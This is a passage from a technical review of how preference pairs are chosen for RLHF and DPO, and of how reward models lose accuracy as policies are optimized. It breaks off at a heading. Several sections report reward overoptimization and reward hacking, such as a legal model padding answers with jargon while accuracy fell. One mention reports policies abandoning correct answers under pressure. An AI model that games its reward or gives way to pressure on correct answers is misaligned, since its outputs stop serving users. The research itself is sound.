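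Feng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B using a Skywork reward model instead of people to label responses. The labeller could compare only two responses at a time, so the best-versus-worst scheme used the policy's implicit reward to pick two of eight responses for it to judge. The table gives the final value of the KL-penalized objective, where higher is better. Iterative DPO collects a large batch of labels between rounds of training, and online DPO collects new labels at every step.

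| How each pair is made | Iterative DPO | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples from the current policy | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight, labelled afresh | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| One sample from the policy, one from the starting model | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 |

PILAF came first in both settings, and in iterative DPO it reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. Its lead over best-versus-worst pairs was much smaller in online DPO, where the two methods achieved similar rewards at the same KL divergence and PILAF got further in the same number of steps. Best-versus-worst pairs also beat random ones in both settings, so their lower information per label did not make them a bad choice here. Since the same reward model supplied the labels and scored the results, the experiment doesn't test either method on real human disagreement.

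### Pairs whose order is still in doubt

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* sets a different goal, which is to get the order right for every pair in a pool with as few labels as possible. Its simpler algorithm repeatedly labels the pair with the largest

remaining uncertainty = half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated gap|

If a pair's estimated gap is 3, plus or minus 2, the interval is wide but lies entirely above zero, so another label is unlikely to change the order. If another pair's gap is 0.2, plus or minus 0.5, either response could still be the better one. This algorithm labels the second pair, whereas a rule based only on the interval's width would label the first.

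The algorithm can need far fewer labels than a rule based on width. Suppose a pool contains 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. The rule based on width spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of 10,000, while the algorithm needs on the order of 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. The paper also gives a more complex algorithm. The leading term of its label requirement is within a factor of about 1.2 of the minimum for any method if the widest gap in the pool is at most 2, and within a factor of about 51 if the widest gap is 6.

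In experiments on Anthropic's human-labelled dialogues, the simpler algorithm was consistently more accurate than five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early but then stopped improving. Choosing the pairs closest to a tie did worse at first but eventually caught up.

The selection test with N = 8 measured whether the reward models also picked better answers. It expressed the new method's extra gain in quality as a percentage of each alternative's gain over a random pick. A result of 10% would mean that if the alternative improved on a random pick by 1 point, the new method improved on it by 1.1. On average, the new method beat all five alternatives at three label budgets and with both judges, but some confidence intervals included zero and the gains over D-optimal design were small.

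The goal is also questionable because it counts every pair equally. Misordering two responses whose rewards differ by 0.1 does the policy little harm, yet being 95% sure of their order would take about 1,600 labels on that pair alone. The pool in the experiments also contained only one pair per prompt, so the algorithm selected which prompts to label but not which responses to compare.

### Nine rules on the same prompts

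Melikidze and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of ways to choose two responses to the same prompt. In each round, ActiveUltraFeedback collects answers to 64 prompts from each of 30 open models, which range from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. An ensemble of small networks, built on a frozen reward model, scores the answers, and the spread of the scores indicates their uncertainty. A rule then selects two answers to each prompt. The judge, Qwen3 235B, rates both from 1 to 5 on four aspects of quality, and the one with the higher average becomes the chosen response. The ensemble trains on the new pairs before the next round.

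The team averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, instead of taking a single digit. In a test on about 60,000 pairs, whole-number ratings produced ties 14.7% of the time, and the averaged ratings produced none.

The team built a dataset with each rule and trained a separate 8B reward model on each dataset. The gains below are on RewardBench 2, where the model scored 0.290 before this training.

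| Rule | Pair | Answers judged per prompt | Average rating gap | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Two random answers | 2 | 1.0 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four and a random other | 4 | 0.9 | 0.287 |
| Max-min | Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 3.3 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 1.6 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain preference | 2 | 0.5 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that could each be the best | 2 | 0.3 | 0.224 |
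| MaxMinLCB | A strong answer and its closest rival | 2 | 0.2 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | Probable best and probable worst | 2 | 2.8 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap | 2 | 2.6 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference of at least 0.02 as meaningful. By that standard, max-min pairs beat random ones, and DeltaUCB narrowly beat max-min. Max-min also needs the judge to rate all 30 answers to each prompt. For the 60,829 prompts, that is 1.8 million ratings per aspect, compared with about 122,000 for DeltaUCB. The fixed pair of Qwen models, an idea from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, did far worse than random pairing. The team attributes this to a lack of diversity.

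The evidence for DeltaUCB is weaker than it appears in the table. When the team repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the average gain was 0.282 for DeltaUCB and 0.277 for DRTS, about the same as the 0.278 for random pairs. The standard deviation for DeltaUCB was only 0.011, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop from 0.339. The team tuned some settings separately for reward models and for DPO, and the repeated runs may have used different settings from the main runs.

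The label savings were also smaller for reward models than for policies. The abstract's claim of equal or better results with as little as one-sixth of the data applies to policies trained directly on the pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on a full dataset without active selection, a saving of roughly a third. On the Skywork prompts, the original preference data, which Skywork had curated for reward modelling, was still better than the data produced by any of the new rules.

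### Uncertain pairs, wide gaps or random pairs

ActiveUltraFeedback is weaker evidence for favouring wide gaps over uncertainty than it first appears. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB did poorly, but they come from research on finding the best option and tend to pair two excellent answers, so their results are evidence against that kind of pair. InfoMax, which directly targets uncertainty about the preference, had a gain 0.019 above random pairing, just short of the threshold.

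The best gap also depends on the labeller. Moderate gaps are informative only if labellers sometimes disagree, as people do. An LLM judge gives nearly the same label every time, and on close pairs that label may reflect small quirks of the judge, so wide gaps are safer. None of these studies collected new human labels, so the predicted advantage of moderate gaps over best-versus-worst pairs still needs a direct test.

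Choosing pairs carefully can also help less when all the responses come from one model. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained policies of up to 7B parameters with online DPO. Their active method first picked the prompts where the policy's output was most uncertain, and then the pairs with the widest gap in implicit reward. It didn't consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. It did help in one unstable case, when Gemma 2B was trained to be harmless. Random pairs lowered the model's average score on general benchmarks by about 10 points, with large differences between seeds, while active selection left the score almost unchanged. The study tested only one active method, so it doesn't rule out the others.

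Best-versus-worst pairs can also hide the selector's mistakes. Suppose the selector gives its top score to a response that is only average. If true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, people will still prefer that response to the worst of 64 about 91% of the time, so the label will rarely show that the selector overrated it. The response would lose to a typical one about half the time, which would contradict the selector's confident prediction that it would win. Developers can therefore find more of these errors by comparing the top-scoring response with a typical one.

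For human labels, it is reasonable to choose pairs with moderate gaps in predicted reward whose responses differ in varied ways. The prediction doesn't need to be precise, because any pair on which 80% to 98% of people agree gives at least two-thirds of the maximum information about the scale. A second reward model trained on labelled random pairs would be a useful comparison, but a fair one only if both datasets cost the same, including the compute for generating and scoring responses that nobody labels.

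## Does best-versus-worst data work when the policy is trained on it directly?

Much of the evidence about best-versus-worst pairs comes from policies trained on them directly with DPO. These pairs usually help when N is small. With dozens or hundreds of samples per prompt, they start to produce worse policies, and the worst response seems to be the main cause.

### What a pair does to the policy

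DPO's implicit reward for a response, β times the log ratio between the policy and the starting model, is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if training has made it less likely. Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with weight

β · σ( implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen )

At the start of training, the policy and the starting model are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has weight β/2. The formula doesn't include the selector's scores, so a pair of nearly equal responses gets the same initial weight as a pair of an excellent response and a terrible one.

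Suppose the starting model writes each of the five answers to "Why is the sky blue?" equally often, and β is 0.1. A separate reward model can represent a 97% preference for A over E by scoring them 3.4 apart. For the same preference, DPO has to raise the ratio of A's probability to E's to e³⁴. A's probability can only rise fivefold, from 20% to 100%, so nearly all of the change must come from making E less likely. The loss would be just as low if A's probability fell to 2%, as long as E's fell far enough. B, C and D would then receive the remaining probability, although the pair contains no information about them.

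*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) describes a general weakness of losses that use only relative rewards. When the data cover few of the possible responses, training often lowers the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses, and the policy drifts towards responses outside the data. The quality of the two responses relative to the policy's usual output also matters. If both are better, DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response when it should raise it.

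With unlimited data and perfect optimization, these problems would disappear. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that if the chosen and rejected responses are independent, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y) · ( p⁺(y) / p⁻(y) )^(1/β)

A developer would get the same policy by learning Pukdee and colleagues' log-ratio reward and then optimizing it with the KL penalty. Any difference between the two policies comes from limited data and imperfect training.

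### From five samples to 400

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao and colleagues tested how DPO policies change as N grows. They started with their own fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B and the publicly released instruction-tuned versions of both. They sampled between 5 and 200 responses from each model to every UltraFeedback prompt and used ArmoRM, an open reward model, to select the best and the worst. They then compared the trained policies on AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model to compare each policy's answers to 805 questions with GPT-4's. The main measure was a win rate adjusted for answer length.

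None of the four models improved steadily. Llama-3-8B fluctuated, Mistral-7B got worse, and the instruction-tuned Mistral model improved slightly before declining. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which started at 23.8%, declined most clearly.

| Samples per prompt | 2 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 31.9% | 45.2% | 46.9% | 43.0% | 43.1% | 42.0% |

With 805 questions, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is up to about 1.8 points, so the rise from 5 to 20 samples could be noise. The fall from 20 to 400 is probably real. Even the policy trained with 400 samples was far better than the starting model, so the main drawback of a large N is wasted effort.

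The experiment kept β fixed for each model as N grew. In the idealized case, the scale of the learned reward grows with N − 1, so the KL penalty was effectively about 50 times weaker at N = 200 than at N = 5. This could explain some of the decline but can't easily explain all of it, because Xiao and colleagues also found pairs from the same large candidate sets that worked well at the same β.

### Twenty-one reward positions

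To find those pairs, Xiao and colleagues generated 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their scores. They then took the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring responses, along with those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. They built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of these seven positions and trained all four models on each dataset, producing 84 policies.

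In most cases, the best pair had a chosen response at μ + 2σ and a rejected one at μ − 2σ. This pairing took Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 48.18%, about 3 points above the conventional best and worst of five and about 5 points above the best and worst of the same 200 responses. Pairs with small gaps did badly. Choosing μ + 2σ over μ + σ, for example, gave only 34.63%. But none of the 84 policies was worse than its starting model.

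The team repeated part of the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 responses per prompt.

| Rejected response | Win rate, best of 400 chosen | Win rate, μ + 2σ chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of 400 | 42.0% | 39.4% |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| μ − σ | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| μ | 48.2% | 46.8% |
| μ + σ | 42.3% | 35.2% |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4% | – |

The researchers call μ − 2σ crucial, but in their results any rejected response from μ − 2σ to μ worked about equally well when the chosen response was the best of 400. It matters more that the rejected response is neither the very worst nor close to the chosen one. Using the very best response as the chosen one did little harm by comparison, so most of the harm from best-versus-worst pairs comes from the choice of rejected response.

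They also tried rejected responses at μ − 3σ and μ − 4σ, and found no real difference from using the minimum. This is unsurprising because, if scores are normally distributed, the worst of 200 responses is on average about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so the response closest to μ − 4σ is nearly always the worst one.

Their practical remedy is to take the worst of five random samples as the rejected response and the best of all n as the chosen one. As n grows, the chosen response improves and the rejected one stays the same. Three of the four models improved steadily from n = 5 to n = 200, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved until n = 100 and then slipped slightly. The method also worked when a Skywork reward model selected the responses, and scores on four academic benchmarks did not fall below those of the original model.

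Xiao and colleagues describe the worst of five samples as a stand-in for μ − 2σ. Under a normal distribution, it is only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, well inside the range that worked. The remedy is therefore sound, but the gain is hard to estimate. The conventional method with five samples reached 45.2% in their own run, while the paper introducing SimPO, a variant of DPO, had reported 48.2% for it. Pairing the best of 400 with μ − 2σ reached 49.1%, only 0.9 points above the SimPO paper's figure.

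### Low loss and poor generalization

Xiao and colleagues compared training loss on six datasets, all with the highest-scoring response as the chosen one. Best-versus-worst pairs gave the lowest loss but a mediocre win rate, which they interpreted as overfitting. When the rejected response was at μ + 2σ, the loss hardly fell, which they interpreted as underfitting.

They support the first reading with a calculation. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of n normal scores grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n). If that gap is put into the DPO loss, the loss approaches zero and its gradient vanishes. But the DPO loss contains the implicit rewards, not the selector's scores, so a wide score gap can make the gradient vanish only indirectly, if the policy quickly learns to tell such different responses apart. A low loss on easy pairs also isn't evidence of overfitting without a comparison to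 the loss on held-out pairs of the same kind.

A simpler explanation is that the worst of 200 responses fails in a way that is rare for the policy. Training against the worst 0.5% of the policy's output can improve only a small share of its answers, while a response at μ − σ has faults that are common in its output. Nobody seems to have checked this by reading the rejected responses.

### Random pairs against the best and worst of six

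Matrenok and colleagues noticed that random pairs sometimes beat best-versus-worst pairs at a much smaller N. They generated six responses per prompt and trained DPO policies on either the best and worst responses or two random ones, using ArmoRM to rank the responses in both cases. They made eight comparisons, covering a Llama model and a Mistral model, two sets of prompts, and training with and without extra fine-tuning on the dataset's chosen responses beforehand.

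Random pairs gave a higher length-controlled reward than best-versus-worst pairs in all four comparisons on Magpie-Air, a set of synthetic prompts, but a lower one in all four on UltraFeedback. The differences on Magpie-Air were between 0.001 and 0.0023, while training as a whole raised the reward by about 0.02 to 0.03. The researchers repeated the evaluation three times but not the training, so differences this small could come from chance variation in a single training run.

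Without the adjustment for length, random pairs won only two of the four Magpie-Air comparisons, both with Llama. In the Mistral runs, best-versus-worst pairs gave a higher raw reward but a lower length-controlled reward, so some of their advantage probably came from longer answers.

The UltraFeedback results agree with those of Xiao and colleagues, who used the same prompts and selector. In their experiment, all four models improved when the number of samples increased from two to five. With two samples, the best and worst are just a random pair. Best-versus-worst pairs are therefore a reasonable default for DPO at N = 5 or 6, though they don't always give the best results.

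Matrenok and colleagues' own method doesn't train on pairs. It moves each response's implicit reward towards a target calculated from the response's quantile among the starting model's responses. The best policy trained this way beat the best DPO policy on AlpacaEval 2 by 2 to 10 points in three of four combinations of model and dataset, and tied in the fourth. Since each method could use the training data that suited it best, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

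### Better chosen responses or wider gaps

If the worst response matters so little, the benefit of a larger N may come mainly from the chosen response. Pan and colleagues tested this on the Tülu 3 starting model. They collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a 27B Skywork reward model, and varied the chosen and rejected responses one at a time. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs.

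| Rank of the varied response | Chosen varies, rejected is the worst | Rejected varies, chosen is the best |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 36.5% | – |
| High | 30.9% | 33.6% |
| Medium | 26.7% | 34.2% |
| Low | 25.8% | 34.5% |
| Worst | – | 36.5% |

Improving the chosen response raised the win rate by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by 2.9. In a further experiment, raising the quality of the chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses stayed roughly constant, while widening the gap with the same chosen responses added 0.8 to 1.4. Best-versus-worst was still the top combination, so there is no reason to avoid it with five candidates.

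Pan and colleagues also show that when the chosen responses are fixed and the rejected ones come from the current policy, DPO with a small β is almost the same as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. In their experiment the two methods scored 37.6% and 35.8%. On this view, contrast helps mostly because the methods that produce it also find better chosen responses.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, by Geng and colleagues, argues nearly the opposite. They trained the same Tülu 3 starting model to prefer responses from a 3B Qwen 2.5 model over those from a 1.5B one. The starting model's average score over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, even though the 3B model was no better overall than the starting model. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data gave 63.0.

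A policy can go beyond its examples. In a small experiment, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4, but DPO on pairs that preferred three headings over two raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a policy to end up much better than its chosen responses, and they prove that DPO can't promote a response missing from the data. But their theorem in effect gives each response its own parameter. A language model shares parameters across responses, so it can learn a direction of change and continue in that direction past the examples.

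Geng and colleagues also built datasets from all 21 pairs of the seven Qwen 2.5 model sizes. Performance rose with the average gap between GPT-4o's ratings of the two responses until the gap reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Improving the chosen responses helped little once they were as good as the policy's own. Two datasets made the policy worse, the ones that paired chosen responses from the 72B model with rejected responses from the 32B or 14B model. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during training, and since both were far better than the policy's own, DPO may have been suppressing good behaviour.

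Pan and colleagues and Geng and colleagues both find that widening an already adequate gap adds little. They disagree about how much the quality of the chosen response matters, perhaps partly because they measured different things. Pan and colleagues' largest effects are on AlpacaEval 2, which is only one of the 11 benchmarks in Geng and colleagues' average. Either way, the practical advice for a developer who samples from the policy itself is to look for a very good chosen response and accept a rejected one that is clearly worse.

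### Pairs from two fixed models

GPT-4o agreed with the size-based labels in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* 80.5% of the time. But a label based on model size also predicts every difference in style between the two models. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature, such as bullet points, predicts which response is the chosen one:

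accuracy = ½ + ½ · | share of the larger model's responses with the feature − share of the smaller model's |

If the larger model puts a box around the final answer in 90% of its maths solutions and the smaller one does so in 30%, the box alone identifies the chosen response 80% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't reduce this. With many models, the response from the model that uses boxes more often is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, so the box predicts the chosen response less reliably.

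Their results with single pairs of models were worse than Geng and colleagues'. Preference data from many models, ranked by a judge, raised the OLMo 2 1B starting model's average score by 4.8 points. Data from single pairs, with the same prompts, lowered it by 0.1 points on average. Six other models from 1.5B to 8B also did worse with a fixed Qwen3 pair than with the multi-model data. Using more generators, still without a judge, closed some of the gap for most models. The two studies trained different models and used different pairs, so it is unclear when a single pair is enough.

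The choice of pair also affects which unwanted behaviors the policy learns. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, four Qwen3 pairs produced policies that abandoned correct answers under pressure 28% to 38% of the time. An OLMo 2 pair left the rate at about 12%, roughly where it had started.

In *Olmo 3*, the Qwen3 pairs and the GPT-4.1-judged pairs improved different benchmarks, and combining them worked better overall than using either kind alone. Before filtering, both kinds favoured long answers. The chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs. The best amount of preference data also varied by task, so training on more pairs could improve one skill and weaken another.

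### What applies to a separate reward model

Biases in the pairs affect both methods, because DPO and a separate reward model learn from the same labels. A bias towards length, for example, should affect both. Using a fixed pair of models can harm a reward model more than it harms DPO, because the reward model has to score responses from models whose style it has never seen. In Melikidze and colleagues' comparison of nine selection rules, the fixed Qwen3 pair gave the largest average gain for DPO (0.137, against 0.046 for random pairs) but the smallest for reward models.

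The decline at large N probably depends more on DPO. Pace and colleagues' reward models kept improving up to N = 64, while Xiao and colleagues' clearest decline had begun by N = 60. However, the two studies used different models, tasks and measures, and nobody has trained separate reward models on the 21 pairings. Extreme rejected responses could still harm a reward model in another way, because its training data would contain few comparisons between ordinary answers.

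The quality of the chosen response matters for different reasons in DPO and in reward modelling. DPO raises the probability of the chosen responses, so mediocre ones can hold the policy back. A separate reward model only has to rank responses, and the policy finds the good ones by sampling. The reward model still needs some good responses in its training data, or it will have to extrapolate when the policy starts to write them.

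Training on pairs of strong responses made Geng and colleagues' policies worse, but such pairs may be useful for a reward model. A reward model can learn that one excellent answer is better than another without making either less likely.

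## Why does a reward model become less accurate as the policy changes?

Policy optimization makes high-scoring responses more common, so the reward model increasingly has to score responses that were rare in its training data. It can get these wrong for two reasons. One is misspecification, meaning that no setting of the model's parameters matches the true reward everywhere, so training produces the parameters that best fit the training responses. The other is poor coverage, meaning that the model could represent the true reward but the data contain too little evidence about the policy's new responses.

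Suppose people prefer longer answers up to 400 words and shorter ones beyond that. The starting model writes between 100 and 300 words, so in every pair people tend to prefer the longer answer. A reward model whose score can only be a linear function of length will learn that longer is better, and more pairs from the starting model won't change this. Once the policy writes 500 to 700 words, the reward model ranks every pair wrongly. A reward model that can learn any curve could fit the data perfectly and still give a 600-word answer any score, because a curve that keeps rising and one that turns down at 400 words fit equally well. Gao and colleagues mention a similar case, in which optimized policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

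### Misspecification

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows in four steps why unlimited data doesn't fix a misspecified reward model.

1. A developer trains the reward model on pairs from the starting model, π₁. With more and more pairs, its loss approaches that of θ°, the parameters that best fit π₁'s pairs.
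2. After some training the policy has become πᵢ. To update it correctly, the developer needs θ\*, the parameters that best fit pairs from πᵢ.
3. By definition, nothing fits πᵢ's pairs better than θ\*, so the loss of θ° on those pairs is at least as high as the loss of θ\*.
4. The two losses are generally equal only if πᵢ is the same as π₁, which is usually true only for the first update. After that, more pairs from π₁ bring the reward model closer to the wrong target.

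Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent. The policy's updates depend on the reward model's scores, so the updates are generally inconsistent too. RLHF may therefore miss the best policy even with unlimited preference pairs and training.

This argument assumes that the reward model can't represent the true reward. If it could, the true reward would be the best fit to the pairs from both policies, and the gap would disappear. The assumption is reasonable for human preferences, but the argument doesn't establish how large the gap is.

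Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this loss of accuracy with a policy that picks points on a plane. The true reward has many ripples across the plane, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units, far too few to reproduce them. The reward model ranked points well near the starting policy, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. The researchers chose this setting to make the effect visible, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is in large reward models.

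Best-of-N data probably makes misspecification worse, because a larger N widens the range of rewards the model has to fit. A larger reward model reduces the problem. Ackermann and colleagues propose giving more weight to old pairs that resemble the policy's current responses, which can also reduce it, but neither method adds evidence about responses missing from the data.

### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage with the ratio π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), which is how many times as likely the policy has made a response. Let C be the largest value of this ratio over all prompts and responses. The policy can then amplify the reward model's average squared error by at most a factor of C:

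E_π[ error² ] = E_ref[ (π / π_ref) · error² ] ≤ C · E_ref[ error² ]

For example, suppose the reward model overrates one type of response by 10 points, and the starting model writes it once in a million responses. This adds 0.0001 to the average squared error on the starting model's responses, too little for an ordinary test to detect. If the trained policy writes this type of response half the time, the same flaw adds 50 to the average squared error on the trained policy's responses.

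A margin involves two responses, so for pairs the factor becomes C². Song and colleagues use this to prove a bound on how far the RLHF policy falls short of the best possible one under the KL-penalized objective. The shortfall is at most a constant times

C · √( average squared reward error on the starting model's responses )

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on connectivity, which Pukdee and colleagues define relative to a chosen test distribution. If the test pairs come from the policy and the training pairs are random samples from the starting model, connectivity is at least 1/C². This bound falls as C grows during training, even though the dataset hasn't changed.

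For RLHF with bounded rewards, Song and colleagues require a limit on the ratio only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the starting model, a condition they call local coverage. DPO needs global coverage, which limits the ratio for every possible policy, because DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit. Without global coverage, a DPO policy can fit the starting model's responses accurately and still put probability on responses that the starting model never generates.

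Local coverage can still be a very weak guarantee. The required KL radius is 2R/β, where R is the largest absolute reward the model can give, so with R = 5 and β = 0.05 it is 200 nats. Even within a small radius, the largest probability ratio can be enormous, because KL divergence limits the average logarithm of the ratio and not its maximum. With a divergence of one nat, a response that the policy writes 1% of the time can have become about e¹⁰⁰ times as likely. The theorem helps explain how a small error can become a large one, but it can't be used to certify a particular training run.

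A dataset of 60,000 random pairs will probably contain no example of a type of response that occurs once in a million. In principle, a large enough dataset would cover every type of response, since a language model gives every response some probability above zero.

### How far best-of-N pairs reach

Selecting the best of N moves the chosen responses away from the starting model's average output. Their density at quality quantile u is N uᴺ⁻¹, and the average of log u under that density is −1/N, so the KL divergence from the base distribution is

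log N − (N − 1)/N

This grows very slowly. The last two columns of the table show how often both responses in a pair come from the best 1% of the starting model's output.

| N | Divergence of the chosen responses | Both in the top 1%, best versus random | Both in the top 1%, best versus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 nats | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 8 | 1.2 nats | 0.04% | almost never |
| 64 | 3.2 nats | 0.26% | almost never |
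| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | 1.0% | almost never |

The formula holds when no single response has a noticeable probability. Otherwise it overstates the divergence, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves tighter upper bounds for that case. For instance, if the starting model has only five equally likely answers, the divergence can't exceed log 5, or 1.6 nats, however large N is.

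Trained policies often move much further from the starting model than best-of-N selection does. In the idealized case, pairs made with N = 8 and a penalty of β = 0.1 lead to a policy 3.3 nats from the starting model, while the chosen responses in those pairs are 1.2 nats away. Song and colleagues measured 45 and 69 nats for DPO policies of two sizes that wrote summaries of at most 53 tokens. Adding a KL penalty calculated on the policy's own responses lowered these figures to 27 and 49. Best-of-N selection would need more than a trillion samples per prompt to reach 27 nats. Ackermann and colleagues trained summarization policies by reinforcement learning and plot their results on a scale that runs to 80 nats.

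The last two columns may matter more than the distance. A policy that has improved a lot writes mainly responses that would have been among the starting model's best, and the reward model has to rank these against each other. At N = 64, a dataset of 60,000 best-versus-random pairs contains about 160 comparisons between two such responses, while the same number of random pairs contains about six. The chosen responses in best-versus-worst pairs are just as far from the base distribution, but these pairs contain essentially no such comparisons because each excellent response is paired with a terrible one.

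KL divergence alone doesn't show whether the training data cover a policy's responses. Suppose there are 40 places in an answer where the starting model picks evenly between two equally good words, and the policy always picks the first. That adds 28 nats without changing the quality. But if the policy learns to write a flawed response that the starting model writes once in a million answers, that adds only 0.08 nats when it does so in 1% of its answers, and 13.8 nats when it does so in all of them. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods have optimized a policy, because some changes increase the divergence without affecting the reward, while others are small but directed at the reward.

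A small logged divergence is therefore weak evidence that the reward model is still accurate. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained against a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, accuracy on 84 held-out items fell from 50% to 33%, while the logged KL stayed below 0.01. If that log averages over tokens, as training software often does, the divergence for a 300-token answer would be about 2 nats, which is still less than for best-of-64. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 examples had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers had gained citations and legal jargon and grown by an average of 86 words.

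### Measuring overoptimization

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurement of overoptimization in 2022. They used InstructGPT's 6B reward model as the gold reward model, which labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred in each of 100,000 pairs. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against each smaller model and tracked the gold score.

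With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed two formulas:

best-of-N: gold score = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d (a − b log d)

Here a describes the early gains and b the later losses, and both depend on the reward model and the method. Under the best-of-N formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at four times the peak's KL divergence. Under the reinforcement learning formula, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats. It correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

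Larger reward models had lower losses. With fewer than about 2,000 pairs, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 pairs didn't help, but training on 8,000 different pairs clearly did. A 6B policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2B one, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement. In this setup, a KL penalty acted like early stopping and didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence, although the team thought this might depend on their training settings.

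Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution. Their results fit both this explanation and misspecification. A larger model reduces misspecification because it can represent more reward functions, and more distinct pairs improve coverage. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes, and it used ordinary pairs instead of the best and worst of many responses.

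The smooth curves are also averages over many prompts, and the gold score on a single prompt can fall and then rise. To the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a small reward model was "A sponge". The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher learned reward but a lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge.

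Later work found the same pattern with other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to policies trained with DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold measure. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), overoptimization can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

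*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds a rule for how far to optimize with a given amount of data. For M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) )

The proof assumes that the responses' true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so a policy can't expect to gain by favouring those others. The best of 2M normal draws lies at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean, so a KL budget much larger than log M doesn't help. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the useful budget by about 6 nats and the maximum gain by just under 40%.

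In the experiments, the peak gold score followed this law closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model. A curve proportional to log M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact shape is uncertain. The policies only chose among, or reweighted, 8,192 responses from the starting model, which limits the divergence to about 9 nats. The rule is therefore better supported for best-of-N answering than for reinforcement learning, which can raise the probability of responses that would never appear in 8,192 samples.

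Reinforcement learning can also go wrong when the reward comes from rubrics, which list criteria for a good answer. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the training measure climbed to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. The gold scores came from benchmarks outside the training distribution, where the damage was greatest, so some of the gap reflects a change of prompts as well as a change of policy.

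Optimizing a flawed reward can make true quality rise and then fall, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarizes research in which quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the reward's errors favour the responses that optimization makes more common.

### When held-out accuracy misleads

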